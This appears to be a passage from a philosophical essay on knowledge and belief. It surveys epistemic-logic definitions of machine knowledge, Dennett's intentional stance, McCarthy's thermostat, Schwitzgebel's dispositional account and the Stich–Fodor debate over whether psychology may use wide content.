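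Knowledge in this sense is factive, since the actual point is one of those at which *p* has to be true. The definition does not treat knowledge as belief with something added, and it applies to machines that nobody would say have beliefs. Within a single system, an agent's local state determines what it knows. Two identical robots in the same local state can differ in what they know only if different systems describe them, for example because one works in a factory where sensors never stick and the other in one where they do.

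We would normally say that someone can know a door is open by looking, even though eyes occasionally fail. But under the definition, if the sensor fails in even one run of the system, the agent doesn't know the door is open, however unlikely that run is. What an agent knows therefore depends on which possibilities the theorist includes in the system.

The burglar's persistence has a counterpart in this model. Suppose an agent's local state keeps a complete record of its earlier local states, and the agent knows at midnight that there was a diamond in the house at midnight. It will still know this at dawn, because any history that fits its record at dawn also fits its record at midnight, and there was a diamond in all of those histories. Human knowledge is less secure, since people forget and find misleading evidence.

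### What an agent must know in order to act

The definition also yields general results about behaviour. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2015), Moses states a principle he calls the knowledge of preconditions. Suppose that a robot's movements depend only on its local state, and that it never drives forward unless the door is open. Then, whenever it drives forward, it knows that the door is open. If it did not know this, there would be another point at which it had the same local state and the door was closed. Because its local state was the same, it would drive forward there too, contrary to what we supposed.

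With history 3 in the system, therefore, no program that uses only the latest reading can get the robot through the open door in history 1 and also keep it from hitting the closed door in history 3. The robot's designer has to add another sensor or accept that the robot will sometimes stay where it is or crash.

Halpern and Moses used the same approach to analyse a puzzle about two generals on opposite hills, who will win only if they attack together. One sends a messenger with a plan to attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that he knows it. The second can send a confirmation, but he will not know whether it arrives, and the same problem affects every later message. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, meaning that both generals know the plan, both know that both know it, and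 so on without end. If messengers can always be captured, no number of messages will produce common knowledge. So if the generals would not attack without any messages, and must never attack alone, they will never attack.

These results partly support Stich. The robot in history 1 makes the same movement whether or not history 3 is possible, so its local state is enough to explain that movement. The robot's knowledge explains why the design is safe, which depends on how the robot's local states are related to the door across many histories. An engineer could replace "knows" with its definition, and the explanation would be longer but otherwise the same. But a description of the local state that left out the surroundings would not show why one design is safe and the other is not.

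### Robots that carry information without representing it

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling used much the same definition to design robots, an approach they called situated automata. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986) defines a machine's state as carrying the information that *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation where the machine is in that state. The designer describes the robot's circuits and surroundings, then proves what information each state carries.

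For example, suppose a door takes at least three seconds to close and a robot's sensor is accurate. A switch inside the robot comes on when the sensor detects that the door is fully open, and goes off two seconds after the last such reading. Whenever the switch is on, the door was fully open no more than two seconds ago, so it cannot yet have closed. The designer has proved that the switch, when on, carries the information that the door is not shut. The robot itself contains no sentence about doors and does not reason about how fast they close.

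If the building's owner fits a door that closes in one second, the proof fails, and the switch no longer carries that information. The robot is unchanged, but it may now drive into the door. People would naturally say that it wrongly takes the door to be open. Information in this sense is always true, so the definition cannot describe the robot's mistake, and we need something more like belief.

### The cost of the definition

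Under this definition, agents know all the logical consequences of what they know. If *p* is true at every point where an agent has a certain local state, and *q* follows from *p*, then *q* is also true at all those points. The agent therefore knows *q*, even if it could never work out that *q* is true. A computer that stores a thousand-digit number knows the number's prime factors, although it might take far longer than the age of the universe to find them.

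Under the definition, every agent knows every mathematical truth, because these truths hold at every point. The student in Stich's example knows that there is no greatest prime number whether or not the person who told him was guessing. A student who writes the opposite also knows it, so the definition cannot explain why the two students give different answers.

Ordinary reasoners do not treat knowledge as standard logics of knowledge do. Bio and Khemlani note that in these logics, if Olga knows there is a queen in a deck of cards, then she knows there is a queen or a king. They think people would find this inference unacceptable, since nobody has mentioned a king.

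One remedy is to require that the agent also be able to work out the answer. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) proposes a version of this that gives each agent a procedure for answering questions from its local state. The computer with the thousand-digit number then knows the factors in the new sense only if its procedure finds them. This version can distinguish the two students, but it does so by describing what goes on inside each of them. Whether the procedure is reliable and its answers are true still depends on the rest of the system.

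## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

A robot that drives into a closed door because its sensor has stuck seems to believe that the door is open. Stich and Fodor would look inside the robot for a state that counts as a belief. Several other philosophers hold that a belief report describes a pattern in what a system does in its surroundings. On their view, the report can be true even if no part of the mechanism corresponds to the belief.

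### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this view, often used the example of a chess computer. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, sets out three ways in which Dennett thought someone could predict the computer's next move:

- From the physical stance, we use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to keep track of.
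- From the design stance, we use what we know about the program and assume that the machine will run as its designers intended.
- From the intentional stance, we work out which move would be reasonable, given the machine's information about the game, and expect it to make that move.

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict from the intentional stance. To take this stance, we attribute to the system the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We then expect it to do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett thought we could find out whether this usefully predicts the system's behaviour without first deciding whether it "really" has beliefs.

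He imagined two robots, each built to behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes resemble Mary's as closely as you like. Sally's program produces the same actions from the same inputs but computes them differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's behaviour as well as Ruth's, so the three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance. Stich's syntactic theory, which classifies states by their causal relations to one another, would probably have to classify Sally's states differently from Mary's.

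### A vending machine in two countries

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett described an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he called Q, and the machine then delivers a drink. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also produces Q, and we would say that the disc has fooled the machine.

The machine responds to Panama's quarter-balboa coin in the same way as to a US quarter. Suppose a Panamanian company chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, and installs it unaltered in Panama.

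| Where the machine works | Coin | State | What we would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US quarter | Q | It has correctly detected a quarter |
| United States | Quarter-balboa | Q | It has made a mistake |
| Panama | US quarter | Q | It has made a mistake |
| Panama | Quarter-balboa | Q | It has correctly detected a balboa |

The mechanism is the same in both countries, but Q counts as detecting a different coin in each because the machine is used for a different purpose. Under the principle of autonomy, a theory of the machine's behaviour could not use this difference. But the Panamanian owner needs it to say how often the machine gives away a drink for the wrong coin.

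This is easy to accept about a vending machine because its owners decide what it is for. Dennett made the more controversial claim that people's states get their content in much the same way, with natural selection and personal history taking the place of the owners. He concluded that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person's state represents, just as there may be no exact moment at which Q stops being about quarters.

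### When is a pattern real?

If beliefs are only a means of prediction, they may seem to be useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered this worry by asking when any pattern is real. He printed several rectangles of 900 black and white dots. A program had produced each one by printing alternating black and white bars, ten dots wide, and then adding a different amount of random noise.

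Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots don't fit the bars, we can describe the bars in a short phrase and then list the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so the list adds only about 90 bits. The noisiest rectangle has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has thought of that description.

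Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown notices some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does more work for each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no reason to say only one of them has found the true pattern.

He then turned to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Some small patterns travel across the grid, regaining their original shape every few ticks. In principle, a huge arrangement of such patterns could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who recognised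 the chess program could predict the grid's future by working out the best move, instead of using the rule to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. This is riskier than using the rule, because the program may play badly and stray cells may wreck the computer.

A scientist who predicted everything Ann does without mentioning her beliefs would miss a pattern in her behaviour, just as the person who uses only the rule misses the chess.

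Fodor thought that a pattern of belief in behaviour must come from a matching pattern of inner sentences, partly hidden by noise. Dennett replied that the pattern might instead result from many small processes, none of which is belief-like. Natural selection and learning favour well-designed behaviour, so creatures can come to follow sensible rules without containing any statement of them. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics in the same way.

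Almost any regularity in people's behaviour would allow a shorter description, so passing the test for real patterns does not make belief a scientific category. Dennett pointed out that scientists also accept simplified models that make errors, such as Newton's mechanics or an economic model in which every trader is perfectly rational. But he did not measure how much shorter a description of human behaviour becomes when it mentions beliefs. Millhouse (2021) has proposed a different test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. The test is meant to support a stronger realism about beliefs than Dennett's.

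### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reached a similar view from engineering. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. The blog post *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012) lists three of them: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold and that it is OK. The thermostat's one goal is that the room should be OK.

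McCarthy distinguished between whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful. An ascription is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a human being. It is useful when it helps us to understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or to repair or improve it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is straightforward but not very useful, since we already know how the device works. Ascribing beliefs is most useful when we know little about a system's structure.

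Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when we have the whole program. We usually cannot observe its current state, and simulating what it will do may take far too long. Ascribing beliefs can also let us make general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish. Engineers may find a fault more quickly by looking for a false belief. For example, if a house is cold because someone has put a lamp under the thermostat, we can say that the thermostat believes the room is warm enough, and move the lamp. McCarthy thought we could then examine the mechanism only as closely as needed to see how the false belief arose.

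McCarthy's condition for legitimacy, that an ascription give the same information about a machine as about a person, is stricter than his thermostat example suggests. A woman who believes that the room is too cold will probably also put on a jumper, complain, or expect her guests to be uncomfortable. The thermostat just turns on the heating, so "believes the room is too cold" gives much less information about it than about her. McCarthy's answer was to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and to refuse to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". That is reasonable for an engineer, but it leaves open how much of the human pattern a machine must share before the same word gives the same information about both.

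McCarthy also suggested that some everyday concepts have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. Suppose one ski instructor says that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames how he distributed his weight. They watch a film and agree that the first instructor was right. They can settle this without describing an entire alternative world because they share a theory of skiing in which a skier's knees can change while everything else stays the same. Such a concept may seem to have no meaning when we try to define it in terms of the exact state of the world, but it can still be precise enough for the people who use it. If belief is such a concept, neuroscientists' inability to define it in terms of neurons is no objection to using it.

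### Belief as a set of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) develops a version of the view that is closer to everyday talk about people. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will typically say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. Such dispositions make up the stereotype for that belief, and a person has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough. The stereotype includes feelings and inferences as well as behaviour, which distinguishes Schwitzgebel's account from behaviourism and makes it harder to count a thermostat as a believer.

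Some failures to act as expected do not count against the belief. A stingy man may deny having any beer because he does not want to share it. We excuse the denial because his motive explains it and leaves the rest of the pattern intact. If he had no such motive, and had heard and understood the question, we would start to doubt that he knew about the beer.

Many people match the stereotype for a belief only in part. Ellen has studied Spanish and sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but when she speaks Spanish, she treats words like "anarquista" as masculine where necessary. Geraldine indignantly denies that her son smokes marijuana, yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit to a therapist that he smokes it. Both women differ from someone who is simply unsure, because each feels confident of one thing in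 some situations and behaves as if the opposite were true in others.

Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all of Geraldine's dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes. We may say that she believes her son smokes if we want to explain her suspicions, and that she does not believe it if we want to predict what she will tell a friend over lunch. The choice changes how we describe her, not her state of mind.

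Schwitzgebel's account deals naturally with Mrs. T, who could still say that McKinley had been assassinated but had forgotten what death was. Stich took her case to show that belief reports depend too much on context for use in science. For Schwitzgebel, she had kept some of the dispositions in the stereotype for that belief and lost others, and a full description of them would leave out nothing about whether she believed it. A scientist could study which dispositions such patients lose first, and why, without deciding whether any of them still have the belief.

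Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, compares beliefs with personality traits. Being extraverted means matching a stereotype that includes enjoying parties and talking a lot, and most people match it imperfectly. The comparison helps the case for a science of belief because psychologists study extraversion even though it has no sharp boundary, and they need not assume that it is a single part of the brain.

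Schwitzgebel also considers a case in which a person's inner state doesn't match her behaviour at all. Suppose a scanner finds a sentence in Andi's brain meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall, stored wherever Fodor would expect to find her beliefs. But Andi would say that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, and would be surprised to hear otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks we should deny that she believes the stored sentence. A defender of inner sentences could reply that a sentence with no influence on what Andi says or expects is not stored as a belief. The defender would then be making behaviour part of the test for having the right inner state, and so conceding part of Schwitzgebel's view.

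Dispositions can depend on circumstances. In Schwitzgebel's version of the Twin Earth example, Wayne lives on Earth and his double, Dwayne, lives on Twin Earth. Only Wayne is disposed to treat a glass of water as the same kind of stuff he drank as a child, because Dwayne drank something else. We can therefore say that the two men differ in belief if this disposition matters to us, and that they agree if we care only about how each would run a water-treatment plant. Schwitzgebel regards this flexibility as an advantage, since people's judgements about such cases vary. With this flexibility, however, psychologists cannot use his account to decide whether to classify Wayne and Dwayne together.

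### Do people think of beliefs as inner causes?

Stich's belief-desire thesis starts from the idea that everyday explanations name beliefs as causes of action. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, reviews the psychological research and finds no evidence that people think of beliefs as parts of a mechanism that produces behaviour. He distinguishes causes that produce an effect, as a stone breaks a window by hitting it, from causes on which an effect merely depends, in that it would not have happened without them. Curry's niece would not have owned up to her mother if she had not believed that her mother loved her unconditionally. Her confession therefore depended on her belief, whether or not the belief was a separate part of a process in her head.

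Children who pass tests like the one about Maxi and his chocolate show that they understand how action depends on belief. According to Curry, none of these experiments tested whether children also think of the belief as a cause that produces the action. Researchers often say that people think of beliefs this way, but they support the claim by citing Davidson rather than data.

Curry thinks some findings favour the opposite view. People tend to mention beliefs and desires when they explain what someone did on purpose, and other kinds of causes when they explain accidents. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, participants rated how much each of two people had caused a result that depended on both. When both had acted intentionally, the ratings were similar, even though only one person had a physical connection to the result. This is indirect evidence at best, since the participants were judging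 how people cause outcomes, not how beliefs cause movements. The review therefore shows that a common assumption lacks support, but not that it is false.

Davidson also argued that beliefs cause actions. Suppose Patrick believes that a certain drink is both filling and delicious. Either belief would give him a reason to fetch a bottle, but he fetches it only because it is filling. Davidson thought the "because" must mean that this reason helped produce the action and the other did not. Curry replies that Patrick walks to the fridge hungrily and not greedily, and that these are different actions even if they look the same. But a follower of Davidson can ask what makes the walk a hungry one, if not its cause. One answer is that Patrick would have stayed on the sofa if he had thought the drink delicious but not filling. But if the taste alone would also have been enough to get him up, this comparison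 does not show which belief he acted on.

*Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people require someone's words and conduct to match before they attribute a belief. The experiment had 5,788 participants in 26 samples from 22 countries, and used 17 languages. Participants read about Don, who tells his friends, family and doctors after a brain injury that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat with her or share her bed, and in the other he goes on living with her as before. Each participant read one version and chose whether to say that Don believes she is an impostor or that he does not.

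Among the 5,554 people who passed a comprehension check, 91% attributed the belief to Don when his behaviour matched his words, and 80% still did when it did not. When they did not match, opinion was divided in Iran, and only a slight majority attributed the belief in Guangzhou, China. Rose and colleagues, including Stich, suggest that people generally go by what someone sincerely asserts and consider other behaviour only when there is no such assertion.

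This counts against philosophers who thought that ordinary people would refuse to attribute a belief to someone like Don. It is less clear that people ignore conduct once they have heard a sincere assertion, since the rate fell by 11 percentage points overall and by 34 in Guangzhou. The question also didn't offer an answer such as "partly", which is what Schwitzgebel would say about many mixed cases. But if the suggestion is right, the everyday standard gives speech more weight than his account does. This difference matters for language models because they produce a lot of speech and often little else.

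### Stich's dilemma

Dennett hoped his view would protect beliefs from scientific refutation. If having beliefs requires nothing in particular of a person's brain or program, discoveries about brains and programs are very unlikely to show that people have no beliefs. Stich replied that this protects our ordinary beliefs only if they are close to the ones we attribute from the intentional stance. He argued that Dennett could not make them close enough without giving up what was distinctive about his theory.

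Suppose first that an intentional system has to be ideally rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data implied that a factory was about to explode. Nobody could have worked this out at the time, because it depended on a theorem that a mathematician proved six months later. We would say that Oscar did not believe there was any danger and is not to blame, but an ideally rational system would have believed that the factory was about to explode. If a boy selling lemonade gives the wrong change, we assume that he is bad at sums, but an ideally rational system does not make such mistakes. If belief required ideal rationality, psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have nothing coherent to study. This notion of belief is too different from the ordinary one to be used to defend it.

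Natural selection does not ensure that an animal's beliefs are mostly true. An animal that once fell ill after eating a berry may do well to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of its resulting beliefs about food are false.

Dennett could instead allow imperfectly rational systems and look for whichever imperfections best fit each person. Stich preferred this option, which is close to his own account of belief reports as comparisons with the speaker. But the closer Dennett's notion of belief comes to the everyday one, the more it shares the vagueness that Stich thought unsuitable for science. Stich also doubted that there is any general theory of what a creature ought to believe. For example, it is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect in front of it or only that there is food.

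Dennett accepted that people learn much about one another's weaknesses from experience, but he held that this knowledge rests on a "fundamental generative and normative framework" of rationality. He compared writing an allowance for error into a theory of belief to adding a chess rule that permits a few illegal moves. He thought that when we predict an opponent will forget about a knight, we use a rough generalisation that scientists would restate from the design stance. This keeps the theory tidy, but it excludes research on reasoning errors from the theory of belief, even though psychologists usually describe those errors in terms of what people believe.

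A better reply draws on the example of Jones and Brown. Ideal rationality could be the simple pattern, with human errors as noise. Psychologists who find regularities in the errors are like Brown, who finds a more detailed pattern in the same data. We can then say without incoherence that Oscar fits the detailed pattern but departs from the simple one. This reply requires accepting the second option and some vagueness with it. How much the vagueness matters depends on whether a science can use vague categories, and Stich has since conceded that several successful branches of psychology appear to do so.

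### Can a pattern explain anything?

If believing that a building is on fire is partly being disposed to leave it, "she left because she believed it was on fire" may seem to mean only that she left because she was disposed to leave. A pattern that includes the behaviour would then help us predict the behaviour but not explain it.

Curry defends an answer given by Gilbert Ryle, whose work in the 1940s inspired much of this view. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that a stone hit it, or by saying that it was brittle. The second explanation mentions no further event, but it is still informative, because it implies that the glass would also have broken if someone had dropped it. Similarly, saying that the woman left because she believed there was a fire implies that she would have warned anyone she met on the stairs, and that she would have stayed at her desk if she had known the alarm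 was a test. Neither is likely to be true if she left because she wanted lunch.

This kind of explanation leaves open whether the belief causes the action. Schwitzgebel takes no position, but says that if a vase's fragility causes it to break, a belief can cause an assertion in the same way. He also considers the view that a person's belief is whatever in that person underlies the relevant dispositions, which would make the belief an ordinary cause. On either view, people can share a belief without having the same kind of inner state.

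The cause of a pattern also sometimes affects whether we attribute beliefs at all. Dennett conceded that we would change our minds about some people if we discovered that they were puppets controlled by Martians by radio. Stich pointed out that such puppets would still be intentional systems, since we could predict their behaviour just as well from the intentional stance. But if one of them left a burning building, it would be because of what a Martian believed and wanted.

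Dennett could say that the beliefs belong to the Martian, or to the Martian and puppet together, since the puppet does nothing once the radio is off. He would then need to add that a believer's behaviour must come from its own workings. This requirement is much weaker than Fodor's, because it excludes the puppets without requiring inner sentences. Sally, the robot that behaves like Mary but computes differently, would still count as a believer.

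## Whether explanations of behaviour may mention the surroundings

Stich wants psychology to explain how Brutus's arm moved when he stabbed Caesar, whereas Perry's compensation argument is about why Caesar died. They disagree partly about which of these is the behaviour psychology should explain. They also disagree about causes, because someone who wants to explain Caesar's death may still doubt that it had anything to do with which man Brutus's belief was about.

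### The replacement argument

Stich offered little support for the principle of autonomy in 1978, but in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) he defended it with a thought experiment. A machine records the state of every atom in a man's body and builds a replica. Kidnappers then replace the man with the replica, who goes to work, tells the same jokes and answers questions just as the man would have. Unlike the man, the replica never went to school, but he is equally good at arithmetic because his brain is the same. Stich argued that if psychology aims to explain behaviour, anything the man does not share with his replica "must surely be irrelevant to psychology".

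Stich realised that the replica cannot do everything the man could. Suppose the man had agreed to sell his car to a friend. The replica signs the papers, hands the friend the keys and takes the cheque. But he has not sold the car, because he never owned it. He also cannot keep a promise that only the original man made. So a man and his replica can behave differently, as people ordinarily describe behaviour.

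Stich therefore restricted the argument to what he called autonomous descriptions of behaviour. A description is autonomous if, whenever it is true of someone in a certain setting, it would also be true of any replica of that person in the same setting. "Moves a pen across the paper" is autonomous, but "sells his car" is not.

Stich defended the restriction by comparing people with industrial robots. Suppose a robot performs its millionth weld. If a replica had replaced it that morning, the replica would have made exactly the same weld, but it would have been the replica's first. Nobody expects a theory of how the robot works to explain why the weld was the millionth, since the theory only has to explain the weld and the count can be found in the factory's records. Stich thought that selling a car similarly combines something psychology should explain with facts about the past that it can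 ignore. Scientists in every field choose their own terms for what they explain, and he saw no reason why psychologists should adopt the everyday ones.

The comparison makes a persuasive case for leaving a person's past out of explanations of behaviour, but not for leaving out the surroundings. The replica takes the man's place in the same town, among the same people and objects. If he is thirsty, he opens the fridge the man would have opened, so "opens the fridge" is autonomous by Stich's definition. Because the thought experiment varies only the person's history, it cannot show that the surroundings are irrelevant. To exclude them as well, Stich would have to restrict psychology further, to descriptions that are true of replicas in every setting, and few descriptions apart from those of bodily movements would qualify.

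Even the milder restriction needs more support than Stich gave it. The philosopher Barbara von Eckardt objected that cognitive scientists mostly try to explain capacities, such as understanding language and solving problems, rather than particular pieces of behaviour. Replicas share many of these capacities, so the objection does not show that psychology needs wide content. But a replica in a world where light behaves differently might be unable to see how far away things are, a point raised in the debate about Marr's theory of vision. If psychologists want to explain that ability, a rule about how to describe behaviour does not require them to leave out the surroundings.

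### Fodor's argument from causal powers

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor held that every science classifies things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about. Two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow. Because this claim covers every science, his argument does not depend on a special view of what psychology is for.

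Oscar's mental states and his double's may seem to differ in their causal powers. When Oscar says "Bring water", someone brings him H2O, and when his double says it, someone brings XYZ. Fodor replied that this comparison is unfair because the two men are in different places. If one person can lift a chair and another cannot lift a similar chair because it is nailed to the floor, we should not conclude that the first person is stronger. To compare their strength, we have to give them both the same chair. Similarly, if Oscar's double made his request on Earth, he would get H2O. Fodor concluded that the two men's mental states have the same causal powers and that a scientific psychology should classify them together.

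Fodor used a coin to illustrate the mistake he wanted psychologists to avoid. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle when his coin is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle from one kind to the other, but no particle behaves differently as a result. Fodor thought that distinguishing Oscar's thoughts from his double's in psychology would be as absurd as using these categories in physics. He reasoned that a person's surroundings affect what he does only by affecting his nervous system, and the two men's nervous systems are the same.

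Fodor did not object to all relational properties. He accepted that astronomers are right to use the category of planet, although whether a rock is a planet depends on whether it orbits a star, so one of two identical rocks could be a planet and the other not. Being a planet affects the path a rock follows and therefore what it can collide with.

### Planets and a quiz show

Fodor's concession about planets is hard to reconcile with his argument. Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, points out that he seems committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

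- Things that differ in their causal powers must differ in their internal physical structure.
- A planet and a rock that is not a planet differ in their causal powers.
- A planet and a rock that is not a planet can have the same internal physical structure.

Baker recommends giving up the first claim. But that claim was also Fodor's reason for thinking that replicas' thoughts must have the same causal powers.

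The rule that causal powers must be compared in the same context does not help Fodor. Suppose one rock is a planet, and an identical rock far away follows a similar path only because of how the matter around it happens to be arranged. If we swapped them, each would do what the other had done, just as Oscar's double would get H2O if he asked for "water" on Earth. By this test, being a planet makes no difference to a rock's causal powers. If Fodor uses the test to exclude wide content, he must also exclude the property of being a planet.

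By 1991 Fodor had added a further test. If it is true by definition that a difference between two causes leads to the difference between their effects, the difference between the causes does not count as a difference in causal power. Suppose Oscar drills for water and his double drills for XYZ. It is true by definition that a man who drills because of his thoughts about water is drilling for water, so this difference in their behaviour does not show that their thoughts have different causal powers.

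Baker replies with a case in which the link between belief and effect is not true by definition. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. In another community the same word covers only jadeite. Two women who are replicas of each other live one in each community, and neither knows that there are two kinds of green stone. Each appears on a quiz show, where the host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is. Both answer, "The stone is jade." The English speaker is right, wins the prize and retires. The other woman is wrong and goes back to her job. Until the audiences applaud or groan, the two women are physically the same, but their beliefs have different truth conditions. It is not true by definition that a belief with certain truth conditions wins a prize, since most such beliefs win nothing.

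Fodor could say that the two women are again in different contexts. Baker therefore imagines an international quiz show at which translators work out what each contestant means. Both women face the same judges and the same stone, but only one wins. This satisfies the test, but if such differences count, the test is very easy to satisfy. An original El Greco and a perfect copy would have different causal powers too, because an auctioneer who had traced their past owners would sell the original for much more. Baker's example shows that Fodor had not found a test that excludes wide content and admits planets, but not that psychologists have any use for wide content.

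### Causing a difference and classifying by it

Fodor thought that distinguishing the thoughts of replicas would require a "crazy" causal mechanism, by which distant liquids changed people's thoughts without touching their bodies. Egan replies that this misunderstands his opponents. Burge claimed that a theory may use facts about the surroundings to classify mental states, not that the liquid on Twin Earth changes anyone's mental state. Geologists similarly classify rocks as igneous or sedimentary by how they formed. If animals evolved that were exactly like pterodactyls but had different ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

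Egan illustrates the point with two identical answering machines. A company sells one to a single person, and that machine plays the message "I love you. Please leave a message." The other goes to the Isle of View Hotel, where callers hear "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines make the same sounds, but a linguist would say they produce different messages with different grammar. This does not mean that the machines differ inside. Similarly, we can say Oscar and his double make different requests without supposing that their brains differ.

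The example also raises a problem for Fodor's opponents. The messages differ because of where the machines are, so a difference in behaviour does not have to come from a difference in whatever produced it. Even if Oscar and his double perform different actions, this might be because they have the same kind of mental state in different surroundings. Anyone who wants to classify their mental states as different kinds needs a further reason. Egan objects to H-particles because they explain nothing that ordinary physics does not already explain. If wide content also added nothing to existing explanations, psychologists should drop it for the same reason, but they would have to examine actual theories to find out.

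The philosopher Ron McClamrock thinks wide content helps explain behaviour, and that whether two things have the same causal powers depends on how we classify them. To a chemist, two DNA sequences with the same chemical structure have the same powers. But a sequence may help produce brown eyes in one position on a chromosome and do something else in another, so a geneticist may count the two as different genes. Identical valves in an engine can also have different jobs, one letting fuel in and the other letting exhaust out. If geneticists and engineers can classify things this way, McClamrock sees no general principle of science that would prevent psychologists from doing so.

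His example from psychology is a long drive. Oscar and his double both set out for a city called "Cleveland", which lies east of Oscar's starting point but west of his double's. Neither man knows the way. At first they make the same movements, heading south on roads with the same number and taking the third exit. Then each follows the local signs and asks the way, and they end up travelling in opposite directions. Someone who knows that Oscar wants to go to Cleveland, and where it is, can predict before Oscar himself knows it that he will travel east.

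Fodor can explain the whole drive without any crazy mechanism. The signs differ, so they affect the two men's eyes differently, and from then on the men are no longer replicas. This explanation is correct, but it accounts for the journey one sign at a time. The prediction that Oscar will get to Cleveland does not depend on which signs he passes, and it would still hold if a road were closed or he took a wrong turning. The same issue arose with Williamson's burglar, since what a man does over a whole night can depend on circumstances that have not yet affected him.

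### Could folk explanations be good but not causal?

Owens accepts more of Fodor's case than Baker or McClamrock does but draws a different conclusion from it. Fodor held that a science that gives causal explanations must classify mental states so that replicas share them, and he seemed to grant that folk psychology does not classify them that way. In *Content, Causation, and Psychophysical Supervenience* (1993), Owens infers that we should doubt whether folk psychology explains actions by citing causes classified by their content. The paper begins with Raskolnikov's statement in *Crime and Punishment* that he killed the old woman because he wanted to become a Napoleon. If Owens is right, that statement may explain the murder in some way other than by citing such a cause. The conclusion also threatens Fodor's project, because Fodor modelled cognitive science on explanations that cite causes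 classified by their content.

Saidel replied in *Content and Causal Powers* (1994) that Owens classifies contents widely but causal powers narrowly, and that the conflict disappears if both are classified the same way. If both are classified widely, Oscar's belief is about water and he has the power to ask for water. If both are classified narrowly, he and his double share their beliefs and powers.

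However, we cannot decide which of these views to adopt by appealing to consistency, and Owens could say that the mixture is deliberate. The Twin Earth cases are reasons to think that content is wide, but not that causal powers are, and Fodor's example of the chair is some reason to think that causal powers are narrow. Saidel's view needs an account of how a property can help to explain an action even though the body would have moved in the same way without it.

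### Explanation without a second push

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed such an account in the late 1980s. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks because a few fast-moving molecules hit a weak point. The water's temperature also explains the crack, even though it gave the glass no additional push, because at that temperature some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough to break it, even if those particular ones had missed. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures a result without moving any of the machine's parts.

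Belief can explain action in the same way. A thirsty woman who believes there is water in the glass in front of her will normally be in some inner state that makes her reach for it. As with Ann and her cup, she would still have got the water if the glass had been somewhere else and she had needed to move differently. Her inner state moves her arm, and her belief explains why we should expect a movement that gets her water, without the water having to act on her from a distance.

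What a belief explains depends on how we describe the result. If we ask only why a woman's arm moved, a property she shares with her replicas ensures the movement just as well as her belief about water does. But that property doesn't ensure that she drinks water, because a replica on Twin Earth has it and drinks XYZ. Program explanation therefore allows wide beliefs to explain actions, but gives us no reason to use them to explain movements.

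James Woodward, who had defended folk psychology with Horgan, later gave another account, based on experiments. He argued that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided that the change does not affect the second in some other way. To find out whether a person's surroundings affect what she does, we can ask whether the outcome would change if we altered the surroundings and kept her inner state the same.

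For example, a woman is about to sell her car. Overnight, a court transfers it to one of her creditors. In the morning she has not heard about the decision, and she is in exactly the state she would have been in without it.

| Outcome | If she still owns the car | If the court has transferred it |
|---|---|---|
| She moves the pen across the contract | Yes | Yes |
| She sells the car | Yes | No |
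| The buyer still has the car a year later | Probably | Probably not |

Changing who owns the car changes the action but not the movement. One might object that owning a car is part of what it is to sell one, and so cannot be a cause of selling it. This is like Fodor's worry about effects that are true by definition. The last row avoids the problem because the definition of a sale does not guarantee that the buyer will still have the car after a year.

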